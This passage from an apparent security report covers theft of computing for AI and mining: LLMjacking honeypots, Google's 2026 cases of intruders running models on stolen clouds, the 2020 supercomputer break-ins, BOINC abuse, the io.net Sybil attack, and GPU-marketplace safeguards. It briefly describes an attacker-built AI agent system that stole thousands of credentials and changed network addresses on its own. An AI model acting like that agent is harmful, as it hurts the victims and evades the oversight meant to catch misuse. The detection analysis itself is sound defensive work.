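Other honeypots have recorded the same interest in unprotected models. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 and linked them to a business that resold access. The title of Stevens (2026), *How many states are there in the United States?*, is a question that someone kept sending to his honeypot. He thought the sender was looking for open models to use, not necessarily to attack.

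According to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, AI agents hunting for model keys contacted Amazon's decoys between 3 October and mid-November 2026 and revealed their instructions and the results they had reported. Amazon could not independently verify every result, so these records don't provide a reliable count of victims.

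### Google's findings of September 2026

The honeypots mainly show thieves looking for access to models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, reports two cases of AI work on stolen machines.

One case involves UNC6508, a suspected Chinese espionage group that has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. Google uses the prefix UNC, for "uncategorised", to label a cluster of activity it has not yet matched to a known group. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google observed someone installing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on hacked cloud systems.

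Google only suspects that UNC6508 was responsible. Ticong (2026) includes this qualification in the text of *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* but not in the headline. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations, according to The National CIO Review's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*.

Running the model inside the victim's cloud gave the intruders free computing power and kept their requests away from AI providers that monitor for misuse. As Ticong points out, detection then depended more on the victim's own security. That may be a weak defence against this group, since some victims of earlier break-ins that Google attributed to UNC6508 did not notice the intruders for more than a year. The group used stolen passwords and sent its traffic through computers in the United States, which made its activity look more like normal use.

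The second case happened in April 2026 and began with a GitHub token, a code that lets a program use a developer's account without a password. Someone had left the token exposed. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, gives the sequence:

1. The intruder used the token to enter the victim's cloud account.
2. He switched on AI services there and installed tools for using models.
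3. He started new machines, including, according to SiliconANGLE, powerful GPU machines.
4. He asked for larger GPU quotas so that his AI work could continue.

This intruder took both machines and access to models. Neither Mitchell nor SiliconANGLE reports what gave him away or whether the provider granted the larger quota, so the case doesn't show that quota checks stopped him. However, he had to request that quota, and someone could have checked the request.

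A GitHub token can give an intruder access to a cloud account because developers often store cloud passwords and keys with their code. SC Media's *GitHub tokens used to breach cloud environments* cites research by the security company Wiz, which found that 73 per cent of organisations using private GitHub projects kept cloud credentials in GitHub's storage for secrets. An intruder with a token can pose as the developer, find where the project uses these credentials, and then use them. The EleKtra-Leak miners had also entered cloud accounts through GitHub, so the entry route changed less than what thieves did with the accounts.

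Stolen credentials are a common cause of cloud break-ins. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that stolen or misused identities played a part in 83 per cent of the compromises it examined from the second half of 2025. Demand for stolen AI accounts is growing, and Mitchell reports that their average price more than doubled during 2026. Some credential-stealing software now searches the settings files of AI programming assistants, which can contain unprotected keys.

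Google also described intruders who broke into an organisation's cloud and built an AI agent system there, which stole thousands of passwords and keys from other targets in under six hours. SiliconANGLE reports that the system fixed its own technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator. Its traffic came from the victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate. People had carried out the break-in and given the system its instructions, and Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks in actual use.

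### What still works against stolen AI workloads

Each signal has a different value for the three kinds of theft:

| Signal | Mining on a stolen machine | AI model on a stolen machine | Stolen access to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known code in memory | Strong, unless the memory is encrypted | Weak, because honest customers use the same software | The thief starts no machine |
| Contact with a mining pool | Strong, unless the thief uses a relay | None | None |
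| Quota request | Useful if the thief needs more than the account allows | Useful, especially if the account has never used GPUs | Useful if the service limits requests |
| Billing alarm | Useful but late | Useful but late, and weak for large GPU users | Useful but late, if each request costs money |
| New services or machines in the account | Useful | Useful | Useful if the thief switches on a new model |

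The memory scanner is still somewhat useful against a thief who runs a model. Its tampering check would expose an intruder who altered the operating system to hide his work, but not one who logged in with the customer's password and ran a standard program.

AI theft and cryptocurrency mining can occur on the same machine. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes an AWS machine that served as an AI gateway, passing requests from a company's programs to AI models. Someone installed a common miner on the machine, and a connection to a mining pool was one sign of it. Darktrace had also seen many attempts to log in from outside, but could not confirm that any had succeeded.

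An unauthorised AI model produces less distinctive network traffic than cryptocurrency mining. The thief may first download a very large file of weights, but honest customers download the same files. The model can then answer requests with little traffic, and there is no common server, like a mining pool, that all thieves have to contact. If the model controls an agent that attacks other computers, the scanning and repeated login attempts may be easier to notice than the model itself.

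Quota checks and billing alarms still work because they measure changes in the account, whatever program caused them, but they are less effective for customers who normally spend a lot. If an eight-GPU server costs $50 an hour, one day of theft would add $1,200 to the bill. That is more than half of the usual monthly bill for a company that spends $2,000 a month. For a company that spends $100,000 a day, it is a 1.2 per cent increase in that day's spending, which could easily look like normal variation.

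A thief who uses GPUs that the victim already rents may not trigger either alarm. Many companies reserve machines for months at a fixed price, so using an idle GPU requires no larger quota and adds nothing to the bill. The victim can then detect the theft only by comparing what each GPU is doing with a list of approved jobs. Ticong recommends tracing any unusual computing to an approved project and a known user, and warns that research organisations can more easily overlook theft because they already use a lot of computing power.

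Honest customers also change their usage suddenly. Suppose 500 of a provider's customers ask for GPUs for the first time in one month, and five of the requests come from thieves. If the provider holds every request for review, it catches all five but delays 495 honest customers. Holding only requests that follow a login from a new country would cause far fewer delays, but it would miss a thief who connects through a computer in the victim's own country, as UNC6508 did with American addresses.

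Changing the password isn't enough once the victim has found the theft. Ticong notes that servers, scheduled jobs and new administrator rights remain in place after a reset. The victim should end the intruder's open sessions and replace every exposed key before removing the servers. Otherwise the intruder may still be able to start new ones.

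## The 2020 break-ins at European research supercomputers

In May 2020 research centres across Europe closed their supercomputers after intruders used stolen login keys to move from one centre to another. Some intruders mined cryptocurrency. At other centres, intruders installed tools for getting back in, and nobody has publicly established what they wanted. Research centres usually know more about their users than commercial clouds do, but that gave little protection here because the intruders used real scientists' accounts.

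### How research clusters admit and track users

A research cluster consists of many servers joined by a fast network. Users log in to a few shared machines, called login nodes, and submit their jobs to a scheduler, a program that decides when each job runs and on which of the other servers.

Before anyone can submit a job, a lead scientist normally applies with a description of the research and the computing time it needs. If the centre approves the project, it opens accounts for named members of the team and grants them an allocation of processor-hours or GPU-hours. The scheduler records who ran each job, for which project, on which servers and for how long, and deducts the time from the allocation. A job that runs on 64 GPUs for 48 hours, for example, uses 3,072 GPU-hours.

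Staff can compare these records with each project's approved purpose and notice, for example, when a project on ocean currents suddenly requests GPUs that were not in its proposal. They can also look for servers that are busy without a job from the scheduler. An intruder who submits jobs through a hijacked account avoids the second check, but this uses up the user's allocation, and the user may notice the missing hours. None of these records shows what a program calculates.

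Research clusters are also more exposed than their admission rules suggest. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026) describes how scientists at the University of Bath, where he led the response to the break-ins, start on the university's own cluster and move up to regional and national machines. Heavy users keep accounts on as many machines as they can, so one careless user can give an intruder a way into several centres.

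Long jobs make it harder to fix software quickly. Bath allowed jobs of up to a week on its cluster, Balena, so emptying the machine for an update could take a week or more. Bath updated it only about once a year. Clusters also run heavy calculations day and night, so a busy processor is much less suspicious than it would be on an office server.

### How the intruders moved between centres

Most users log in to a cluster with SSH (Secure Shell), a standard program for controlling a distant computer. A user can log in with a pair of keys instead of a password. He gives the public key to each cluster and keeps the private key, which proves who he is. He can protect the private key with a passphrase, but the cluster's staff cannot check whether he has.

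The evidence suggests this sequence:

1. The intruder logged in to a cluster with a scientist's stolen key or password, often by way of a hijacked computer at another institution.
2. On some clusters, he exploited a software flaw to gain administrator rights, which let him read other users' files.
3. He looked for private keys without a passphrase. SSH also keeps a list of the computers a user has connected to, and often the usernames, so he could see where each key might work.
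4. He used those keys to enter the next centre and started again.

Duo's *Supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks* quotes an analysis by the security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), which coordinates computing for research. The team did not fully understand how the intruders stole the login details, although some victims had found altered copies of the SSH program.

The intruders left two small programs at several centres. One gave them administrator rights whenever they returned, and the other removed their traces from the system's logs. Helling, a physicist with an ordinary account at LMU Munich, found both programs on a server there and worked out what they did (Helling 2020). The files carried dates from more than two years earlier, but intruders with administrator rights can set any date, so the dates do not show how long they had been there.

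Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) reports that the intruders built the programs separately on each victim's machine. The copies therefore had different hashes, and a scanner that checked only for known hashes could have missed a new copy. Administrators could still search for the files by name and location, as advised in *World-wide attack on HPC infrastructure* (2020), a notice from RHRK, the computing centre in Kaiserslautern.

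### How the centres found out

ARCHER, then Britain's national research supercomputer, closed to users on 11 May. According to a University of Edinburgh statement quoted in Paul's *Supercomputers Across Europe Targeted in Crypto-mining Attack* (2020), the university's technology partners were notified of a possible problem that day. University staff then confirmed that the intruders had misused a small number of accounts. ARCHER's operators disabled logins but let running and queued jobs continue, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020).

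Davenport says that the Jülich research centre in Germany warned the German branch of Cray, which had built ARCHER, and that Cray's British branch then told Edinburgh. Bath received a forwarded message late on 11 May with a subject line that did not convey the urgency, and its team started work the next afternoon.

Bath soon found an affected account with access to Balena and blocked outgoing connections. At 18:04 on 12 May the system administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained administrator rights. The next morning Davenport found that an email filter was marking the team's messages about the incident as spam. That afternoon the administrator concluded that the intruders had compromised the cluster, and Bath took it offline.

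Other centres closed in the same week. bwHPC's *IT security incident* lists five unavailable systems in the German state of Baden-Württemberg: bwUniCluster 2.0, ForHLR II, JUSTUS, BinAC and Hawk. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich disconnected its machines, including SuperMUC-NG, but kept their jobs running. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2020) detected malicious activity and closed outside access, though it still produced the national weather forecasts.

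### Mining at some sites and an unknown purpose at others

EGI's team described two incidents. In the first, the intruders mined Monero, using some hijacked machines as miners and others to relay traffic. On at least one system they mined only at night to avoid attention. In the second incident, they installed the two programs for regaining access and removing traces, but EGI did not report mining.

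The mining machines contacted a pool server that Cado Security believed the attackers ran themselves. A centre that checked its traffic only against a list of public mining pools would have missed these connections.

Intruders in both incidents logged in from the same hijacked computer at a university in Kraków, and Cado Security thought the two were probably linked. SecurityWeek reports that EGI left the question open. The shared computer suggests a link, but two groups could have hijacked the same machine. Some logins came from networks in China, but those computers were probably hijacked too, so the logins do not show that the attackers were Chinese.

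Press reports often described all the break-ins as mining. EGI (2020) was more cautious, saying on 20 May that mining software had affected the targets "in some instances". The centres' own accounts also differ:

| System | Closed in 2020 | Return to service | What the operator said about mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims in EGI's first incident | No date given | No date given | EGI confirmed it |
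| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | Planned for 22 May | The university denied it |
| SuperMUC-NG, near Munich | Mid-May | Planned for early June, daytime only | LRZ neither confirmed nor excluded it |
| CSCS systems, Switzerland | 14 May | By 27 May | CSCS called the background unclear |
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May | Davenport doubted it |
| ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0, Karlsruhe | Mid-May | Mid-June | The operator gave no purpose |

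A University of Edinburgh spokesman called reports of mining at ARCHER "incorrect", according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport suspected that the mining elsewhere might be camouflage for another aim, but he offered no evidence of what that aim was.

In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the centre's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, also doubted that the intruders wanted Covid-19 research. LRZ had no major projects on the disease when the first break-ins occurred early that year, and scientists would publish the results anyway. He said staff would immediately notice a sudden rise in power use or a large data transfer.

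Power monitoring might reveal a miner on idle servers. It would be less useful against a miner that replaced other heavy work, because total power use might hardly change. A program that only lets an intruder return uses almost no power, so the lack of a surge could not show that the cluster was clean.

### New keys and a second login step

The centres could not tell which keys the intruders had copied, so they replaced keys and passwords in bulk. ARCHER cancelled all existing passwords and keys and began requiring both a password and a key protected by a passphrase. LRZ also planned to issue new ones, and to admit users only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., when staff could watch the system more closely.

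Some centres reset credentials without finding an intruder. The operators of Isambard, a British regional supercomputer, found no evidence of access but still changed its passwords and forced users to replace their keys, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). Belgium's VSC also found nothing abnormal, but its *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) announced that VSC would revoke every key users had uploaded before that date.

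Bath had a harder choice because users' Balena passwords also gave access to email, teaching software and other university services. The university had 25,000 users, and its students were about to start online exams. Davenport required new passwords only from people who had used Balena between 3 and 15 May. This avoided locking students out of exams, but he later thought his team should have been clearer about which users were at risk.

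Bath also reopened Balena without knowing which flaw the intruders had exploited. It installed the available updates but could not be sure they fixed the flaw. Davenport said in June 2026 that the people who run such systems still had no public explanation. New keys and passwords would lock out an intruder who had only the old ones, but an intruder who stole a new key might have been able to exploit the same flaw again.

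The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology made a more lasting change. As KIT (2020) explains, its clusters returned in mid-June without SSH keys, which stopped scientists from running automated work. Within weeks it introduced a second login step, a one-time code from a small device or telephone app. Users could then have two kinds of key:

- An interactive key allows any command, but the user has to enter a one-time code, at most once an hour.
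- A command key works without a code, so a program can use it automatically. It allows only one command, which the cluster's staff must approve.

These restrictions address weak login checks and careless handling of keys, the two weaknesses that *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (2020) identified after the attack. They make a stolen key much less useful but do not restrict what an authorised user computes.

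### The 2014 case of a researcher who mined bitcoin

In March 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reported that a researcher had mined bitcoin on supercomputers at two universities. He had a genuine account, so a second login step would not have stopped him. insideHPC's *Researcher Suspended for Mining Bitcoins with NSF-Funded Supercomputer* (2014) quotes the report's estimate that he misused more than $150,000 of NSF-supported computing.

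The bitcoins were worth $8,000 to $10,000 at the time, according to Fox News' *NSF suspends researcher who misused supercomputers to mine bitcoins*. He therefore used at least $15 of computing for each dollar of bitcoin he produced. He said he had been testing the machines, but neither university had authorised any tests. The universities also said he had connected remotely and might have tried to hide what he was doing.

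According to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress*, the government later auctioned the bitcoin and returned almost $820,000 to the NSF. The gain came from a rise in bitcoin's price after the misuse, and the mining was still an inefficient use of the machines.

To catch such a user, a centre has to examine what the account is running. The scheduler's records might show only an approved scientist using a lot of processor time, as many others do. A known mining program or a connection to a mining pool would be stronger evidence. Without either, staff would have to notice that the calculations did not fit the project he had described.

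### Sorting jobs by their hardware readings

Researchers have tried to automate part of that comparison. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published labelled records of AI jobs from a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each label gives the type of neural network the job used, such as an image classifier or a language model. The challenge is to infer that type from one minute of data on seven GPU metrics, including power draw, temperature and memory use.

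Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, used records from the same cluster. They tried several ways of making records from jobs of different lengths comparable, including averaging over the whole job. Their best classifiers identified the right type more than 95 per cent of the time, about 5 per cent better than earlier attempts.

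A centre could use such a label as a reason to ask questions. For example, staff could contact the lead scientist if a project approved to analyse medical images ran jobs that looked like language-model training. However, even if the labels were 95 per cent accurate, about 500 would be wrong each month on a cluster with 10,000 AI jobs a month. Some of those errors would wrongly suggest that a team had departed from its approved purpose.

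The accuracy figure also applies only to the types of network in the labelled data, so it does not measure how well the method would recognise a cryptocurrency miner or new kinds of AI work. Unlike users in some later experiments, the users had no reason to disguise their jobs.

### Access to public AI supercomputers

Newer systems give users less permanent access. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 GPUs, admits named users through approved projects. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC Digital Research Infrastructures* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes its login system. Users sign in through an identity provider such as their home university, pass a second check and receive temporary access rights based on their role.

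Isambard-AI issues SSH certificates that expire within a day. An intruder who finds an expired certificate on another cluster cannot use it, whereas in 2020 a stolen key could work for years. The intruder could still do harm by stealing a certificate while it was valid or taking over a session after the user had logged in.

An allocation limits how much computing time a thief can use, but he could still run a model within that limit. An allocation of 5,000 GPU-hours, for example, would run eight GPUs for 26 days. This matters because research organisations still attract intruders who want to run AI models, as the suspected activity of UNC6508 suggests.

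Older clusters have tightened access too. Queen Mary University of London's *SSH tutorial* says that users now need both a password and a key because of the 2020 attacks. But a stricter login does not fix flaws that let ordinary users gain administrator rights. Heidelberg University's *HPC not available due to linux security vulnerability* reports that the university temporarily disabled all login nodes of one cluster over a serious flaw. TUHH's *HPC Partially/Fully Shut Down* (2026) describes a similar closure in Hamburg, where the university shut down all its GPU servers until it could install a patch.

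## Volunteer computing and GPU marketplaces

In volunteer computing and on GPU marketplaces, the machines belong to strangers, so each side has reason to distrust the other. The host, who owns the machine, runs a program that someone else chose, and it might steal the host's files or attack other computers. The customer can't inspect the machine, and the host might read the customer's data, return made-up answers or charge for hardware that doesn't exist. These networks have protections for both sides, but these don't establish whether the person who ordered the work had the right to do so.

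### How BOINC protects volunteers

Most volunteer computing projects use BOINC, the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing. One of them was SETI@home, which searched radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. According to *SETI@home* (2025), volunteers at first had to install a new program each time the scientists changed their analysis. After the project moved to BOINC in 2005, new versions arrived automatically. A network that delivers programs this way could also deliver malware.

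Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, describes the system, whose development he led. It then had about 30 projects and 700,000 active devices, with some 560,000 GPUs among them. A program reaches a volunteer's computer in these steps:

1. The project's staff copy the program by hand, for example on a USB drive, to a computer that never connects to a network. This computer holds the project's private signing key and uses it to sign the program.
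2. The BOINC software on the volunteer's computer contacts the project's server and downloads the program and its input data.
3. BOINC checks the signature before it runs the program.
4. On Windows and Mac computers, BOINC runs the program under a separate account with few rights, so the program cannot read or change the volunteer's own files.
5. BOINC sends the results back to the project.

An intruder who breaks into the project's server can't send malicious programs to volunteers, because the key that signs programs isn't stored there. Input data isn't signed, however, and some projects send a whole virtual machine as input data, which an intruder on the server could replace. Anderson considers the danger small because the virtual machine can reach only its own input and output files on the volunteer's computer.

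Volunteers can limit the memory, disk space and network traffic that BOINC uses, and the hours when it runs. If a project publishes its source code, volunteers can build the program themselves instead of trusting the project's compiled copy.

### How projects check volunteers' answers

A volunteer's computer can return a wrong answer because its hardware is faulty or because its owner is cheating. Some volunteers cheat to collect credit, the points that projects award for completed work. BOINC's main defence is to send the same job to two unrelated computers and accept the answer if both agree. If they disagree, BOINC sends the job to a third computer, and then to others if needed, until enough answers match or it reaches a limit.

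Computers that run the same job correctly can also return slightly different answers because they round numbers differently. A project can therefore accept answers that are close enough, or send all copies of a job to computers of the same type.

Suppose that 5 per cent of hosts cheat independently of one another. The chance that both computers belong to cheats is:

- 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent

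This protection doubles the computing the project needs. Independent cheats would rarely invent the same false answer, so BOINC would catch many of these cases too. The exception is a job whose answer is easy to guess. If a project is testing whether large numbers are prime, for instance, a cheat can answer "no" every time and usually be right. Anderson's remedy is to make the program also return some intermediate results, which a cheat can't guess.

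The calculation changes if one operator secretly holds 30 per cent of the hosts:

- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 per cent

This operator can also make all his machines return the same false answer, and sending out a third copy then makes the project more likely to accept it. In 42 per cent of jobs, one of the first two copies goes to the operator and the other to an honest host. In 30 per cent of those cases, or 12.6 per cent of all jobs, the third copy also goes to the operator, which gives him two matching answers out of three. He receives both of the first two copies in another 9 per cent of jobs, so the project would accept a false answer in 21.6 per cent of jobs.

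In a Sybil attack, an attacker uses many false identities to gain influence over a network. Sending jobs to unrelated computers offers little protection, because an attacker with enough accounts can make their machines look unrelated.

BOINC can reduce the computation spent on double-checking with a method called adaptive replication. The server counts how many jobs in a row a host has completed correctly. Once the count passes a threshold, the server checks only some of that host's jobs, and fewer as the count grows. Anderson says this keeps errors low even with malicious volunteers and brings the total computation close to that of running each job once. A patient operator could still build a good record for each machine before starting to cheat, and would then face fewer checks.

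### Malware that installed BOINC

In July 2024 criminals used BOINC on computers whose owners had never volunteered. *Fake Browser Updates Lead to BOINC Volunteer Computing Software*, by the security company Huntress, describes attacks the company found from 4 July onwards. A user typically visited a hacked website, saw a message offering a browser update, and ran the download. The fake update brought in further malware, which in some cases installed BOINC.

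The installer hid BOINC under names such as SecurityHealthService.exe to make it look like part of Windows, and set up a scheduled task to run it. It also configured BOINC to contact an impostor server whose name resembled that of Rosetta@home, a real BOINC project. Huntress found two such servers. On 15 July one had 8,453 connected computers and the other had 1,579, or about 10,000 in total if no computer appeared on both lists.

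BOINC's code signing protects the volunteers of an honest project from an intruder on its server. It did not stop these attackers, because they ran the fake project themselves and could sign any program. Their servers could collect information about each computer, transfer files and send programs to run.

Huntress could not determine what the attackers wanted. Neither server had issued any jobs by 15 July. The attackers probably weren't after Gridcoin, a cryptocurrency that rewards BOINC users, because it pays only for work on official projects. Huntress suggested that the attackers might sell access to the infected computers to others, such as ransomware gangs, but it had not seen this happen. Huntress often couldn't investigate further because the owners had disconnected or cleaned the machines.

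A second security company, Arctic Wolf, responded to several similar break-ins that month, according to its paper *Abusing BOINC*. BOINC volunteers had noticed the problem earlier, and Huntress found forum posts about it from 26 June.

Few businesses have a reason to use BOINC, so Huntress advised them to set an alert for any installation, especially a renamed copy. These alerts would be less useful at a university where many people run BOINC as volunteers. Staff there would do better to check which server each copy contacts, much as a cloud provider checks for connections to mining pools.

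### False GPUs on io.net

On a commercial network, people can make money from false identities. The marketplace io.net rewarded people who connected GPUs, and in April 2024 it was preparing to distribute a new cryptocurrency token, IO. Someone who appeared to own many GPUs could hope for a larger share of the tokens.

The main account comes from io.net itself. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes the chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, as saying that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that some people used virtualised GPUs sold for the purpose, while others exploited leaked user IDs to make non-existent machines appear on io.net's public list.

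io.net noticed tampering on 25 April, when an alarm reported a surge of changes to the database entries describing the GPUs. According to Binance, io.net's security chief said the attackers had altered these descriptions without gaining access to the GPUs. These accounts suggest that io.net's basic failure was to list GPUs without enough evidence that they existed.

Outsiders already doubted io.net's figures. Chainspot reproduces a 27 April post in which Martin Shkreli, a user of the network, gave four different answers to how many GPUs it had. ABMedia's Chinese-language report *io.net回應攻擊事件* gives the number of active connections before and after io.net's security update.

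| Number of GPUs | What it counted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.8 million | Fake GPUs that tried to connect | Shadid |
| 600,000 | Active connections before the update | ABMedia |
| 564,306 | The highest total Shkreli found | Shkreli |
| 69,415 | A total that did not seem to change | Shkreli |
| 11,107 | GPUs that Shkreli counted by hand on the public list | Shkreli |
| 10,000 | Active connections after the update | ABMedia |
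| 7,648 | GPUs that Shkreli found when he tried to use the network | Shkreli |

Honest hosts also dropped out until they had restarted and updated their software, so the fall from 600,000 to 10,000 doesn't prove that 590,000 GPUs were fake. Shkreli posted his counts during the same few days, so his two lowest figures may reflect that disruption too. No independent count shows how many real GPUs io.net had before the attack.

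After the attack, io.net began to show separate figures for all connected devices and for those that had passed a proof-of-work test, according to Cryptonews' *Io.net CEO Details Recent Sybil Attack and New Security Measures*. The test requires a machine to complete a calculation that takes computing effort. This addresses the main weakness, because a false database entry can't complete the calculation. However, the test doesn't show who owns a GPU, so an operator with 1,000 real GPUs could still register them under 1,000 names.

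### Containers on shared GPUs

Marketplaces that rent out GPUs need to protect the host and its other tenants from the programs each customer runs. *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, from the marketplace Vast.ai, says that each customer works in an unprivileged Docker container, which has no administrator rights over the host machine. Customers can reach only their own data, which Vast.ai says it destroys as soon as they delete the rented instance.

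Akash Network, a marketplace that records its rental agreements on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), also runs customers' programs in containers. Akash Network's *Confidential Computing* describes giving containers full privileges as a simple way to reach certain security hardware, but rejects the idea because a tenant could then look into other tenants' programs and read their secrets.

Containers share the machine's operating system, so a flaw at that level can affect every tenant. In 2025, researchers at Wiz found a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that lets containers use NVIDIA GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that a malicious container could break out and take full control of the host machine because the toolkit mishandled hooks, small programs that run while a container starts. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

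The impact could include data theft or alteration, according to an NVIDIA advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2025). An intruder who controls the host could also install software outside the container, where it might keep running after the rental ends and the marketplace deletes everything inside the container.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of a related product, the GPU Operator. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.0 as vulnerable. A US government assessment of 18 July 2025, included in MITRE's public vulnerability record, listed no known attacks using the flaw.

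A large cloud company can install such an update on all its machines. On a marketplace of independent hosts, each host has to install it, and a tenant may not know whether their host has done so. The marketplaces recognise the risk. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Vast.ai asks outside researchers to look for flaws that let a tenant break out of a container or read another tenant's GPU memory, and places these flaws in its highest priority group.

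Hosts can reduce the danger by giving each tenant a separate machine, but this leaves some hardware idle. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* describes sharing a machine as a trade-off between security and efficient use. Another option is a micro-VM, a small virtual machine that contains a single container. Each micro-VM has its own operating system kernel, so a program that breaks out of its container must still escape the virtual machine.

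### What a marketplace host can see

A container does little to protect the tenant from the host. Akash Network states that in a standard rental the host's operating system has full access to the container's memory. A dishonest host could therefore copy a tenant's private model or read the questions people send it.

Marketplaces have mostly relied on reputation to prevent this. Vast.ai argues that its hosts have little incentive to look at customers' data, because earning verified status takes time, misuse would damage a host's reputation, and finding valuable data among many rentals would be expensive. This argument seems reasonable for ordinary jobs but less convincing if a host knows that a tenant has a valuable model, since one theft might be worth more than years of rent.

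Tenants may also know little about the host. Vast.ai lets them choose to rent only from vetted data centres. But the listings generally gave only a location, and Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Vast.ai*, still wanted to know more about the underlying provider.

Since the summer of 2026, Akash tenants have been able to request a micro-VM with encrypted memory. Only hosts with suitable processors can offer it, and Akash still describes the feature as experimental. Osuri warns in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that requesting encryption doesn't prove the tenant has received it. Proof requires attestation from the hardware, which Osuri's own demonstration did not include.

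Osuri also points out that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, don't encrypt the data they pass directly to each other. This weakness matters when a tenant splits a large model across several of them.

Encryption stops an honest host from scanning memory for rogue software, as it does with Google's Confidential VMs. Akash's version also switches off the GPU's performance counters, so the host loses some readings that might show what kind of work is running.

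### Who can stop a job

An Akash host agrees to a job before he knows what it is. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* describes the sequence:

1. The tenant publishes the hardware he needs, such as one GPU and 16 GB of memory.
2. The hosts' software makes bids automatically, usually within two minutes.
3. The tenant accepts a bid, which creates a lease.
4. The tenant sends the host a manifest, a file that lists the programs to run and their settings.

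The host can read the manifest once it arrives. Akash Network's *Operations* also lists blocking particular container images (the packages containers start from) as a routine task for hosts. This could keep out a well-known mining program under its usual name, but a tenant can easily repackage it under another name.

Image names are even less informative about AI models. In Osuri's demonstration, the container starts with the standard version of Ollama, a program for running language models, and downloads the model afterwards. The manifest names the model in this case, but a tenant could start the same container and choose a model later. A host who blocked Ollama altogether would turn away many honest customers.

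A host who objects to a job can end the lease. Akash Network's *Lease Management* lists four reasons the host can record: technical instability, planned closure of the machine, the tenant's failure to send the manifest in time, and "unspecified". None refers to abuse, so a host who removes a mining program or a suspected rogue agent would probably have to choose "unspecified", and other hosts couldn't learn from that record why the lease ended.

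Until June 2026 an Akash host could always end a lease at once. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* then introduced optional notice periods of between one hour and 30 days to give tenants time to move their work. During the notice period only the tenant can end the lease, and the tenant continues to pay. The published rules make no exception for abuse. A host who has agreed to 24 hours' notice and discovers that a tenant's program is attacking other computers would have to let it run for another day or break the agreement by disconnecting the machine.

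A job also stops when the tenant's prepaid funds run out. This limits a thief with a small balance, but not one who can keep adding stolen money.

### What tenants have to prove

Akash gives each account a digital certificate so that only the account's owner can manage its jobs. According to Akash Network, certificates last a year by default. A certificate shows that the same account has returned but doesn't give a legal name, and the steps for renting a machine on Akash don't include checking the tenant's identity.

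A tenant's payment method partly determines how much an investigator could learn about them. Akash has one website that accepts credit cards, which leaves a billing record, and a separate version for customers who prefer to control their own cryptocurrency keys. An AI agent with access to such keys could in principle rent a machine without providing a card or an identity document.

Marketplaces check hosts more closely than this. To pass Akash's official audit, a host must publish details about their equipment, run a test program and join the company's online forum. Customers can then restrict their jobs to audited hosts. These checks help customers avoid dishonest hosts but don't help a host recognise a thief among the customers. The identity checks the US government proposed in 2024 would have addressed part of this problem.

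### How TOPLOC checks a remote model

A customer who pays for answers from a particular AI model may want proof that the host used it. A host could save money by running a smaller model, or add hidden instructions that make the model advertise a product. BOINC's method of comparing results from two hosts would double the cost and would still be vulnerable to an operator with many identities.

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, developed a cheaper check. It uses activations, the numbers that a model calculates internally on the way to an answer. The check has four steps:

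1. The host runs the model. After every 32 tokens (words or parts of words), his software takes the activations from the model's last internal layer and keeps the 128 largest, together with their positions.
2. The software turns these 128 points into a polynomial, a formula whose curve passes through all of them. A polynomial through 128 points needs only 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each, so the whole proof takes up 258 bytes. Storing all the activations for 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes in the smallest model tested.
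3. A verifier gives the prompt and the finished answer to his own copy of the promised model. He doesn't need to generate the answer again word by word, so the model can process all the tokens at once.
4. The verifier compares his 128 largest activations with those in the proof, and accepts small differences because GPUs round numbers differently.

A computer stores a floating-point number mainly as an exponent, which gives its approximate size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC accepts a proof if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the differences between the mantissas are small.

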